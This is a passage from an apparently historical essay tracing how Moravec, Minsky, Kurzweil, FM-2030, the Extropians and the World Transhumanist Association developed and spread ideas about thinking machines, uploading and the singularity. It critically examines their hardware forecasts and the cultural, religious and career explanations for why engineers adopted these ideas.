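- **Penrose's own position.** The brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

Moravec's surgery would preserve the patient only if strong AI is true. If Searle is right, people who uploaded themselves would die and leave behind convincing but unconscious replacements. Penrose complained, fairly, that *Mind Children* did not mention that anyone disputed strong AI.

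Moravec did argue the point in 1999, after Searle reviewed a book by Ray Kurzweil. In the review, Searle used his well-known example of a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, Moravec (1999) replied that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce each second of intelligent conversation, and that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on his billions of notes, not in his head. Moravec also suggested that a system able to attribute feelings to others could attribute them to itself. This might explain why a machine would believe it was conscious, but it doesn't show that the machine would feel anything.

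Moravec's assumption was disputed but not eccentric. The biologist John Maynard Smith, discussing Penrose's book in The New York Review of Books, thought it plausible that any computer "formally similar to a brain" would be conscious. Penrose expected that computers would never achieve genuine insight, but in 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had eluded mathematicians for sixty years. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reported that mathematicians who examined the proof had an impression of creativity and intelligence. If performance is the test, this counts against Penrose's forecast, but not against Searle, who never denied that a machine could perform.

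### From the retina to a date

For *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports some ten times a second whether its patch of the image contains, for example, an edge or a movement. A program needed about 100 instructions to produce one such result:

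1,000,000 fibres × 10 results a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain was much less certain, because the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second, or about a million times the power of a desktop computer. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every 20 years, so a millionfold improvement would take 40 years, and a personal computer would match the brain in about 2028.

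If the true multiplier were 1,000 or 100,000, the estimate would change tenfold. Because growth is exponential, a tenfold increase takes just under seven years at that rate, so the date would move only to about 2021 or 2035.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec switched to the multiplier based on volume. This raised his estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions a second, but he still expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He had concluded from newer figures that computers were now doubling in power every 12 months, rather than every 18 months as in the 1980s or every two years as before that.

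The growth rate matters more than the size of the brain estimate. The waiting time is:

years = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

Moravec wrote that AI programs typically had 500 million instructions a second available in 1998. Starting from there, the formula gives these dates:

| Brain estimate, in instructions a second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
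|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 trillion | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |

Moravec's 1998 forecast was about right for hardware. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could do 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same as a general-purpose computer's instructions.

Moravec's first forecast, of ten years from 1976, had failed badly. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his early date had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. He may have been thinking of an earlier draft, because the 1976 essay gives the cost as a million dollars.

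Moravec also used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, or one-thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this as confirmation. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate were ten times lower, Kasparov would have been using a third of his brainpower, and if it were ten times higher, one three-hundredth. Neither is obviously absurd, so the match does little to show which estimate is right.

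The computing power Moravec forecast might be enough for an intelligent robot but could be far too little for an upload. A hundred trillion instructions a second, shared among 100 billion neurons, comes to 1,000 a second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce the overall results of groups of about a thousand neurons. An upload, however, has to preserve one particular person's memories and character, which may depend on much finer detail.

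### Was hardware enough?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec compared AI with early flight, arguing that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Evolution had produced intelligence more than once, which suggested to him that it was not very hard to design. Researchers with fast machines could try many crude methods and improve the ones that worked. In 1998 he added that computers in general had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because AI researchers had moved to cheaper machines and had to share their budgets among more people. Once AI programs began to run faster, machines learned to transcribe speech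 and drive across country.

This is decent evidence that slow computers had held the field back, and the later success of much larger neural networks supports that conclusion. But it does not show that faster computers were enough. By Moravec's own account, the speech programs also had to learn from hundreds of hours of recordings, and researchers had to develop that method. Vinge, who relied on the same hardware trends, expected many false starts in the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only when computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

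Penrose granted that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for someone who already accepted strong AI. But he thought extrapolating from the retina gave only weak evidence, because biologists knew too little about what the different parts of the brain do.

### Minsky's replacement brains

Marvin Minsky took up the subject in *Scientific American* in October 1994. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) began with failing health instead of computer prices. Minsky predicted that people would first replace worn-out body parts, then add to their brains, and eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely. His method was close to that of Drexler, and he had written the foreword to Drexler's book eight years earlier.

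Minsky also had a low estimate of how much a person knows. He cited experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who had found that people commit new material to long-term memory at no more than about two bits a second. At that rate, someone who learned for 12 hours a day for 100 years would store about 3 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or about 250,000 times as much. The two figures measure different things, since Landauer tested what people could recall or recognise and Moravec estimated storage capacity. Anyone planning to copy a mind would need to know which figure was relevant, but neither man could establish that.

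### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil came to the subject from industry, where he had founded companies that made music synthesisers and reading machines for the blind. His first book on it, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), was largely a history and survey of AI. It predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and one did in 1997. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) went much further and predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge during the twenty-first century.

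In the second book, Kurzweil also set out what he called the law of accelerating returns, which he expanded in a 2001 essay of that name. He argued that any single technology improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. By then a new technology has begun to improve. He counted five such technologies in computing since 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each reached or approached its limits, but computing as a whole kept getting cheaper. He therefore expected another technology, perhaps three-dimensional circuits, to take over when ordinary chips could not shrink any further.

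Moravec had made a similar argument from similar evidence. His 1998 chart covers 150 machines from 1900 onwards and curves upwards even on a scale where exponential growth would be a straight line. He also pointed out that experienced engineers had predicted the end of progress in chips in the mid-1970s, but progress sped up instead. Kurzweil went further by calling the pattern a law and applying it to technology in general, and even to biological evolution.

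He explained the upward curve with a feedback loop. Knowledge makes computers more powerful, and powerful computers help people to gain knowledge faster. If W is the amount of knowledge, this gives dW/dt = aW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, so Kurzweil multiplied the right-hand side by a second growing term:

dW/dt = a × e^(bt) × W

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Growth is therefore faster than exponential but remains finite at every date, unlike in von Foerster's population curve or Solomonoff's projection of an infinity point. Kurzweil's singularity is a period of extremely rapid change, not a mathematical singularity.

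His most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic assumes the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240, or 20,460 years. But progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether its rate has doubled.

The law's weak point is its assumption that another technology will arrive. Five technologies give only four examples of one replacing another, and nothing in the argument guarantees a fifth. Computing is also a favourable example. Passenger aircraft became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but most now fly at about the same speed as jets did in the early 1960s. Supersonic airliners were technically possible but cost too much to run.

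Kurzweil's forecast for the brain depended heavily on continued acceleration in computing. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections making 200 calculations a second, or 20,000 trillion calculations a second in total. That is 200 times Moravec's figure and would take nearly eight more years to reach at one doubling a year. Yet he expected $1,000 to buy this much power by about 2023, several years before Moravec's deadline, because he thought the doubling time would keep shrinking. The doubling time did not keep shrinking, and a $1,000 graphics card in 2023 had at most a tenth of the power he predicted.

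### Books, magazines and technical papers

Moravec directed a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Minsky had helped to found AI as a field. But their writing on machine succession appeared in popular outlets, which suggests that the idea had only a limited place in robotics research by the 1990s. Moravec's 1976 essay appeared in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine that also ran factual articles. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* as a book for general readers, and *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists notices in *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*. Minsky's article appeared in a popular science magazine, and Kurzweil published his 2001 essay on his own website.

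Other pieces went to readers who already shared the interest. Moravec (1994) addressed the first Extropy Institute conference in *The Age of Robots* and published the 1998 hardware forecast in the *Journal of Transhumanism*. *The Universal Robot*, a Moravec paper in NASA's collection of technical reports, is one of the few exceptions. It predicts that robots will progress from the abilities of simple invertebrates to those of reptiles and beyond.

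None of these was a specialist robotics journal, whose referees would have had to judge whether the evidence supported the forecasts. Harvard did ask McCarthy to assess the manuscript of *Mind Children*. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication mainly because many readers would find the ideas interesting. He called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", and thought Moravec should be franker about the wishful thinking in his plans for tiny computers. He also wanted Moravec to cite at least one standard AI textbook and credit the science fiction story "Waldo" with the idea of a mechanical hand that amplifies its user's strength.

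## Who connected the writers, the enthusiasts and the laboratories?

Moravec, Minsky and Kurzweil wrote about machine successors mainly for general readers or people who already shared their interest. Other people ran many of the magazines, courses and societies that brought these readers together. Few of these organizers worked in laboratories, and one of the first was an Iranian-American novelist.

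### FM-2030

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a diplomat's son born in Belgium in 1930, played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics and later worked briefly for the United Nations. Bidoun's *The Future Takes Forever*, a profile that draws on his notebooks, recounts that he had published three novels by 1966 and then became a professional futurist. In *Optimism One* (1970) and *Up-Wingers* (1973), he predicted that technology would bring abundance, dissolve nations and abolish death. He later changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he would turn 100. He died of cancer in 2000, and the cryonics organisation Alcor preserved his body.

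Bostrom calls him one of the first professors of future studies and says he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s. Much of his later teaching was adult education. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that his new book, *Are You a Transhuman?*, grew out of two decades of courses at the New School and at UCLA Extension, the university's continuing education programme. According to SNAC, a database of archival records, he taught his UCLA seminar, "Major Transformations: The Next 20 Years", from 1979 to 1991 and advised companies and government agencies after 1981. This advisory work doesn't show that their engineers took up his ideas.

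The clearest evidence of FM-2030's influence is in *Neuropolitics* (1977). Bell and Taillandier found that the psychologist Timothy Leary quoted *Up-Wingers* there while arguing that psychedelic experiments foreshadowed an immortal future for humanity. The science fiction writer Robert Anton Wilson was one of Leary's co-authors. In 1995 Max More wrote that both men had clearly read FM-2030, and the quotation supports this, at least for Leary.

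FM-2030's influence on More himself is harder to date. More made the remark in a tribute to FM-2030 in *Extropy*, seven years after the magazine's first issue, so it is evidence that he admired FM-2030 by then, but not that FM-2030 had first inspired him. The two men also had different politics. FM-2030 expected technology to make private property obsolete and wanted a United Nations centre to plan human reproduction, whereas More wanted markets to replace the state.

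### Did More take "transhumanism" from Huxley?

In 1990 More published the essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". He used "transhumanism" for philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More says that the modern movement coined the term independently and that Julian Huxley's use of it came to light only years later.

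More has an interest in this version, because it makes his essay the beginning of the movement. His dates are also unreliable. He says FM-2030's chapter on "transhumans" appeared in a 1972 book, but Bell and Taillandier list it in one from 1974. He also dates the Extropy Institute's first conference to 1995, although Moravec spoke at it in 1994.

Other evidence still supports More. The movement had been using the word for eight years when Quinn asked the Extropians' list in April 1998 whether anyone knew Huxley's writing. A 1999 message to the same list, *Re: "Post-humanism": The right term?*, says that several people had come up with "transhuman" independently. The message is apparently by More, so it doesn't independently confirm his account, but he was writing to people who had been there and could have corrected him.

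Huxley probably wasn't More's source for the term "transhumanism", but FM-2030 may have been. FM-2030 had been writing about "transhumans" since the 1970s, and his book with the word in its title came out in 1989. The *Los Angeles Times* covered the book that January, when More was a student in the city. FM-2030 never called his own ideas "transhumanism", as More points out, but adding "-ism" to a word already in use is a small step.

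### *Omni* and *Whole Earth Review*

*Omni* mixed science reporting with fiction and futurism, so a reader who bought the magazine for its stories could also come across technical forecasts and proposals. The mathematician Vinge published his first article on the singularity there in 1983, and a 1986 cover story promoted the engineer Drexler's ideas. According to *The Conquest of the Future*, Reason's review of McCray's book on O'Neill and Drexler, *Omni*'s monthly circulation peaked at more than a million in the early 1980s. That was at least 250 times the membership of the L5 Society, the space-colony group.

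*Whole Earth Review* was much smaller, but its editors were more closely involved with the people they wrote about. It grew out of Stewart Brand's magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*. Brand had earlier created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture guide to tools and ideas. He promoted space colonies in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, to the dismay of many readers who wanted a simpler life on the land. The Point Foundation, which came out of the catalogue, helped pay for O'Neill's first conference on space colonies, at Princeton in 1974. The conference made the front page of *The New York Times*. Brand later took up nanotechnology, and *Whole Earth Review* printed Vinge's long paper on the singularity in 1993.

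Circulation figures show how many people could have seen an article, not how many read it or acted on it. Individual testimony is more informative. *Reason*'s reviewer recalls reading *Omni* as a child and discovering space colonies and life extension through Leary's books at about the same time. FM-2030's ideas could plausibly have reached this later enthusiast through Leary, but the reviewer became a journalist rather than an engineer.

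Drexler reached industry more directly. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, and deliberately put it near Silicon Valley. Its early supporters included Mitch Kapor of the software company Lotus and John Walker of Autodesk, which made design software.

### *Extropy* and its mailing list

More and Tom W. Bell were students at the University of Southern California when they started *Extropy* in 1988. Bell often wrote as "Tom Morrow", and More had changed his surname from O'Connor to express his goal of constant improvement. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

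"Extropy" was meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. He turned it into a set of principles, first published in 1990 and revised several times. Bostrom lists five from the early years:

- **Boundless expansion:** people should seek more intelligence, longer lives and more room, without accepting any permanent limit.
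- **Self-transformation:** individuals should keep improving their minds, bodies and characters.
- **Dynamic optimism:** people should expect good outcomes and work to bring them about.
- **Intelligent technology:** people should use science to overcome the limits that nature has set.
- **Spontaneous order:** people acting freely, as in a market, can coordinate better than a central authority can direct them.

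Later, More replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control but is less plainly libertarian. The magazine's early politics were more radical. Bell and Taillandier describe articles on private law and on space settlements outside any government's reach. Bell proposed a floating community, Extropia, to be located in international waters, which he considered the last free place on Earth.

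Bostrom recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s, groups interested in cryonics, space or life extension often had little contact. His claim that the institute brought them together is supported by the range of people who contributed to *Extropy*. In 1991 the magazine carried an article by Arel Lucas and Keith Henson on how to "sell" cryonics. Henson was an engineer who had co-founded the L5 Society. Two years later the magazine published an interview with Mark Miller, a computer scientist who had written a technical paper with Drexler. Moravec spoke at the institute's first conference. These people connect *Extropy* to space colonies, cryonics, nanotechnology and robotics, and their involvement is much better evidence of a connection than a similarity between ideas.

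The mailing list attracted more people with technical careers. Bostrom names four of its more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s:

- Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP;
- Alexander Chislenko, who also worked in software;
- Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden;
- Robin Hanson, who had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA before he became an economist.

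The list's members discussed subjects such as AI, uploading, nanotechnology and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Bostrom admits that the quality of the messages varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. He was a member, so he may be judging them generously. The archive survives, so historians can check who wrote what and when, but not who read the messages without replying.

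*Extropy* gave leading engineers such as Moravec, Drexler and Vinge an audience, introduced them to each other's work, and passed their ideas on to newcomers. They can't have got those ideas from the magazine, because all three had set them out by 1982, six years before it began. Bostrom says that many people first met transhumanism on the mailing list in the mid-1990s.

### The World Transhumanist Association

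In 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, and David Pearce founded an association that grew partly out of the same list. They wanted a movement open to people of any political outlook and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings. Bell and Taillandier find that the association also sought academic respectability in its early statements, so Bostrom did not add this aim in hindsight in his 2005 history.

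The founders sought respectability largely by publishing documents. They issued a short declaration of principles and a long list of frequently asked questions. Bostrom wrote the list with substantial contributions from Pearce, More, Sandberg and the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis, and more than 50 people commented on drafts. The association also ran the online *Journal of Transhumanism*, which published Moravec's 1998 forecast of computing power.

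The association began to organise more formally after Bostrom met the sociologist James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker in 2001. All three taught at universities, but none worked in a laboratory, so the association did more to connect transhumanism with philosophy and social science than with engineering. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, fewer members than the L5 Society had in 1981.

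### Who took part in Hanson's discussion of the singularity?

Hanson thought Vinge's idea had lacked critical examination, and in 1998 he tried to get it some. He told the Extropians in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words and that 13 had responded. Vinge would answer the comments, and anyone on the list could then join in. The open discussion ran from 6 to 20 September.

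Hanson named all 34 invitees, including himself, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and Vinge replied to each commenter. Hanson did not give the invitees' occupations. The table sorts them by their main work at the time.

| Main work | Replied | Invited only |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, AI and engineering | Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Eric Drexler, Carl Feynman, Hal Finney, Francis Heylighen, Mark Miller, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Nick Szabo |
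| Physics, mathematics and statistics | Gregory Benford, Michael Nielsen | Freeman Dyson, I. J. Good, Cosma Shalizi, Frank Tipler |
| Biology and neuroscience | Anders Sandberg | William Calvin, Gunther Stent, Gregory Stock |
| Economics | Robin Hanson | Brad De Long, Hal Varian |
| Philosophy | Nick Bostrom, Max More | None |
| Writing and publishing | David Brin, Damien Broderick | Kevin Kelly, Gayle Pergamit |
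| Unclear | Mitchell Porter, Damien Sullivan | Dan Clemmensen, Eugene Leitl |

Some of these choices are debatable. Benford was a physics professor who also wrote science fiction. Brin had a doctorate in science but made his living from novels. Hanson and Yudkowsky's later book of debates calls Yudkowsky an "AI theorist", but in 1998 he was a self-taught teenager.

The scientists and engineers in the first three rows make up 21 of the 34 invitees, but only six of them replied, compared with four of the six philosophers and writers. Drexler, Minsky, Moravec, Dyson and Good were among those who did not. The invitation list is therefore not good evidence on its own that scientists and engineers were interested in the singularity. The groups are also too small to support a general rule, and people who didn't reply were not necessarily rejecting the idea. Moravec, for example, had a book due out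 that autumn.

The replies are better evidence of interest than the invitations, which show only whom Hanson thought worth asking. But replying did not mean agreeing, and several of the 13 wrote to criticise. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones become harder. Max More thought machines might well match human intelligence but doubted they would quickly go far beyond it.

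In Vinge's earlier conversations, most objections had been to the idea that machines could ever equal human minds. He noticed that Hanson's commenters more often disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. They had largely accepted the premise that outsiders found hardest to believe, so they were a poor sample of scientific opinion.

Under questioning, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. He still leaned towards the stronger claim that nobody can know anything about the future after superhuman intelligence arrives, but said he had found Hanson's more moderate view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

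He also described how the singularity might fail to happen, in what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Suppose the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

effectiveness = c × log(power)

Here c is a constant, and power is measured in multiples of some basic machine. Going from a thousand times the basic machine's power to a million times would only double the software's effectiveness. If hardware doubled every two years, software would improve by a fixed amount every two years, without accelerating. Vinge did not claim this was true. He suggested watching whether engineers of very large systems turned to less predictable, more biological methods, which he would take as a sign that the singularity was coming.

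Hanson was disappointed with the open discussion, and ten days in he conceded that Vinge's concept was not specific enough to keep people on the subject. Yudkowsky claimed Moravec and Drexler as supporters of a strong version of the singularity. In a message of 18 September, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson asked why he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. He also asked whether they all meant the same thing by the singularity, a question that applies to any list of eminent supporters.

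A later reprint, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), lists eight of the original 13 commenters as authors. Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky are not listed, so anyone who relied on that list would undercount the people who took part.

### Influence in both directions

More and Bostrom were philosophers, but they took much of their material from engineers. In his account of the mind, More discusses gradually replacing neurons with synthetic parts, citing Ralph Merkle, the computer scientist who worked on repairing frozen brains. Moravec had described a similar layer-by-layer replacement in 1988. Bostrom's history relies on Good and Vinge for the singularity and on Drexler for nanotechnology.

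Bostrom also drew on Drexler in his moral and political arguments. In 2002 he argued that the need to prevent human extinction could override a country's sovereignty. Bell and Taillandier note that he acknowledged *Engines of Creation* as an important forerunner of this argument.

The philosophers offered engineers a name, a set of principles and a view of knowledge. At the Extropy Institute's first conference, More presented a theory based on the philosopher Karl Popper's work. Under this theory, no belief can be finally justified, and every belief, including the theory itself, should be open to criticism.

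Engineers were also reading philosophy for themselves. Reason reports that Drexler had admired the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Robert Nozick since he was an undergraduate at MIT. In 1988 he and Miller proposed computing systems that would work as free markets, with programs buying and selling processing time and storage.

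## Why did the ideas appeal to engineers?

Drexler's taste for free-market thinkers may help explain why he took up these ideas, but it can't fully explain their appeal to engineers, since the Marxist Bernal held many of the same ideas in 1929. Scholars have proposed four explanations: the ideas looked like sound engineering, they suited the culture engineers lived in, they met a religious need, or they helped careers. All four could be true of the same person, but each predicts that a different group of engineers would take up the ideas, so researchers could in principle test the explanations.

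### Did they look like engineering problems?

The intellectual explanation takes the engineers at their word. Moravec and others who expected thinking machines usually gave some version of this argument:

1. A mind is what a brain does, and what a brain does is process information.
2. No law of physics prevents a machine from processing the same information.
3. Computers have been getting cheaper and faster for decades, and will soon do as much processing as a brain.
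4. Building a mind, or copying one, is therefore a matter of time, money and effort.

Anyone who accepts the first step can treat the rest as ordinary work. An engineer can't quantify a wish for immortality, but can estimate the cost of a computer that runs 10 trillion instructions a second. The leading advocates made such estimates, which is the best evidence for this explanation. Their papers contain many that a critic can check, and Moravec revised his when he had better figures. Fisher and Severini also find that singularitarianism, the movement of people who expect the singularity, emerged partly because of the exponential trends in computer hardware.

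But those trends cannot fully explain why some engineers became transhumanists, because everyone in computing could see them and most did not become transhumanists. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, accepted Moravec's projections of computer power but found them dull.

Fisher and Severini argue that believers and sceptics disagree mainly over nontechnical questions, such as whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and what course technical progress takes in the long run. Knowing how a chip works does not answer any of these. They point out that in 1983 Vinge was surer that the singularity would come than of how it would come, and called the technical process "not important". An engineering proposal would normally have to explain that process.

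The argument applies less well to O'Neill and Drexler, who spent years on the technical process. It also understates the evidence that technical results can provide. Each time a machine performs a task that people thought only a brain could do, they have a little more reason to think that intelligence doesn't need biology.

Many engineers reject the idea that people are machines. When the sociologist John Evans asked American bioengineering professors whether humans are like other complicated machines, only 36 per cent agreed and 52 per cent disagreed (Evans 2024, *Results Bioengineer Survey*). Yet 49 per cent favoured giving people much greater intelligence than they have now. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13 per cent favoured greater intelligence without agreeing that humans are like machines. An engineer can evidently want to enhance people without seeing them as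 machines, although wanting to upload them probably requires something like that view. Programmers and roboticists may also find the comparison with machines more natural than bioengineers do.

### Science fiction, communes and free markets

In 1964, student protesters at Berkeley treated the computer as a symbol of bureaucracy and the military. By the 1990s, many people in the same part of California saw it as a tool of personal liberation. The media historian Fred Turner explains the change in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He distinguishes the New Left, which wanted political change, from the people who founded communes and hoped to change society by changing consciousness. The commune founders had little faith in politics but a lot of faith in tools, and Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* showed them where to find these. Brand and his circle later brought veterans of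 the counterculture together with programmers and journalists.

This helps explain why a Californian programmer in 1990 might have expected technology, rather than government, to transform human life. But Turner also shows that the counterculture had taken much of its outlook from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and the designer Buckminster Fuller, so some of the ideas engineers took from it had originally come from engineering.

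In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron criticized a faith that combined "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". This faith suited skilled workers in the computer industry, who were well paid and fairly independent but had little job security. They objected that public money, much of it military, had paid for early computers and for the network that became the internet. If Barbrook and Cameron are right, the belief that free individuals would build the future appealed to engineers because it flattered them, not because their industry had developed that way.

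In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) suggests another link between libertarian politics and the singularity. If technology will bring the singularity whatever anyone does, nobody needs a government to organise it. The influence could run in either direction, since someone who already distrusts government has a reason to like forecasts in which governments don't matter.

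Libertarian politics fits the early Extropians but fits the wider movement much less well. In January 2006, in reply to complaints on the Extropians' mailing list that the World Transhumanist Association was socialist, Hughes posted the results of two surveys of the association's members (*Politics of the WTA*, 2006). Libertarians of all kinds made up 22 to 23 per cent of the members. The left, from American liberals to communists, made up 35 per cent in 2003 and 38 per cent in 2005.

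In 2012 Hughes wrote that the left had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives combined by two to one. His earlier figures give a ratio of about 1.3 to one for 2003 and 1.6 to one for 2005. Hughes is a democratic socialist. In 2006 he was defending the association against a charge of socialism, and in 2012 he was making the case for left-wing transhumanism, so each summary suited his argument at the time. Neither summary supports the view that most members joined because they were libertarians.

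Science fiction is a more plausible explanation. Ettinger and Drexler both said it had introduced them to the idea of freezing the dead, and Moravec published an early version of his forecasts in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Academic writers on related subjects also mention it often. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 academic publications on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration and found the words "science fiction" in 101 of them and Isaac Asimov's name in 71. These counts don't measure influence, however, and Harris notes that works such as *Star Wars* usually served only as familiar examples.

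A taste for science fiction and an interest in these ideas may also have a common cause. The curiosity that leads a teenager to read about robots could lead them to study engineering and, later, to enjoy Moravec. In that case, engineers who liked the ideas would own a lot of science fiction even if the stories had never persuaded anybody.

### Salvation in technical language

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that medieval monks, more than a thousand years earlier, came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. He argued that the same hope still drove people who worked on space travel, AI and genetic engineering. He found many devout Christians in the American space programme, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. But about nine in ten Americans called themselves Christians in the 1960s, so any large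 American organisation would have employed many of them.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil to ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a flawed world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where people will have new and better bodies. Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, traces Moravec and Kurzweil's idea of a thinking universe back through New Age writers and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan to Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who expected evolution to end in a supreme consciousness. Krüger gives the Enlightenment belief in progress as much weight as religion.

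The engineers made statements that their critics could use. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the coming world "postbiological" or even "supernatural". In a later book, he warned that faster minds might take over the matter, energy and useful thoughts of people who stayed too long on Earth. Hughes compares this fate to damnation for late adopters. Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists.

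Some believers welcomed the resemblance. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association published a comparison of Mormon prophecy with the singularity. It argued that in both, great changes are coming soon, minds and bodies will take new forms, people may live indefinitely, and human work can help bring this about. But these believers were adding technology to a religion they already had, so they are poor evidence that secular engineers were treating technology as a religion.

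Hughes says most singularitarians angrily reject the comparison. He quotes a list of differences from Wikipedia, which he assumes a singularitarian wrote. According to the list, their expectations rest on evidence, people would cause the singularity and could affect its outcome, and insiders get no privileges and unbelievers no punishment. This is true of some authors but not others. Good's intelligence explosion depended on people building the first machine and keeping it under control, but Kurzweil's trends are supposed to continue through wars and depressions whatever anyone does. In Moravec's account, those who fall behind are severely punished.

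The World Transhumanist Association was more cautious than Kurzweil or Moravec. In the 2003 edition of its FAQ, quoted in *Transumanesimo e religioni* (Campa, 2026), it warned that living forever might prove impossible even for people who survived until the technology was perfected. Campa, a sociologist who took part in the movement, stresses that its official goal was a much longer life, not immortality.

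The similarity between these ideas and stories of salvation is weak evidence of engineers' motives. Almost any hopeful plan, including a company's five-year plan, describes an unsatisfactory present, a turning point and a better future. A historian would need letters, diaries or interviews to show that a particular engineer wanted salvation.

Even a proven religious motive would not make a forecast false. Kepler was looking for God's geometry in the heavens when he found that the planets move in ellipses. Forecasts can also be checked without knowing anyone's motives. Health workers confirmed that smallpox was gone by looking for cases, even though a promise to rid the world of an ancient plague sounds like scripture.

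The religious explanation also has two versions. If the ideas fill a gap that religion has left, they should appeal most to people without a religion, but if they appeal to religious habits of thought, religious people should like them most. The available evidence favours the first version. *The Transhuman Heresy* (Bainbridge, 2005) reports a pilot survey in which highly religious people were less favourable to various technologies for transcending human limits. Hughes's Metanexus essay *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* adds that a third of the atheists and agnostics in that survey supported scanning and uploading minds, against 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God. About 100 of the 430 respondents were transhumanists, who are mostly secular, so they probably made the gap look wider than it is in the general public. But Pew Research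 Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* reports a similar pattern.

The intellectual explanation also predicts this gap, because people who believe in an immaterial soul have a good reason to doubt that a scanner could copy it.

### Attention, recruits and money

Geraci also proposed a more worldly motive. Popular books that promise superhuman robots and endless life can raise the prestige of robotics and help researchers win funding. The promises might also attract students who would rather work on the next stage of evolution than on improving factory robots.

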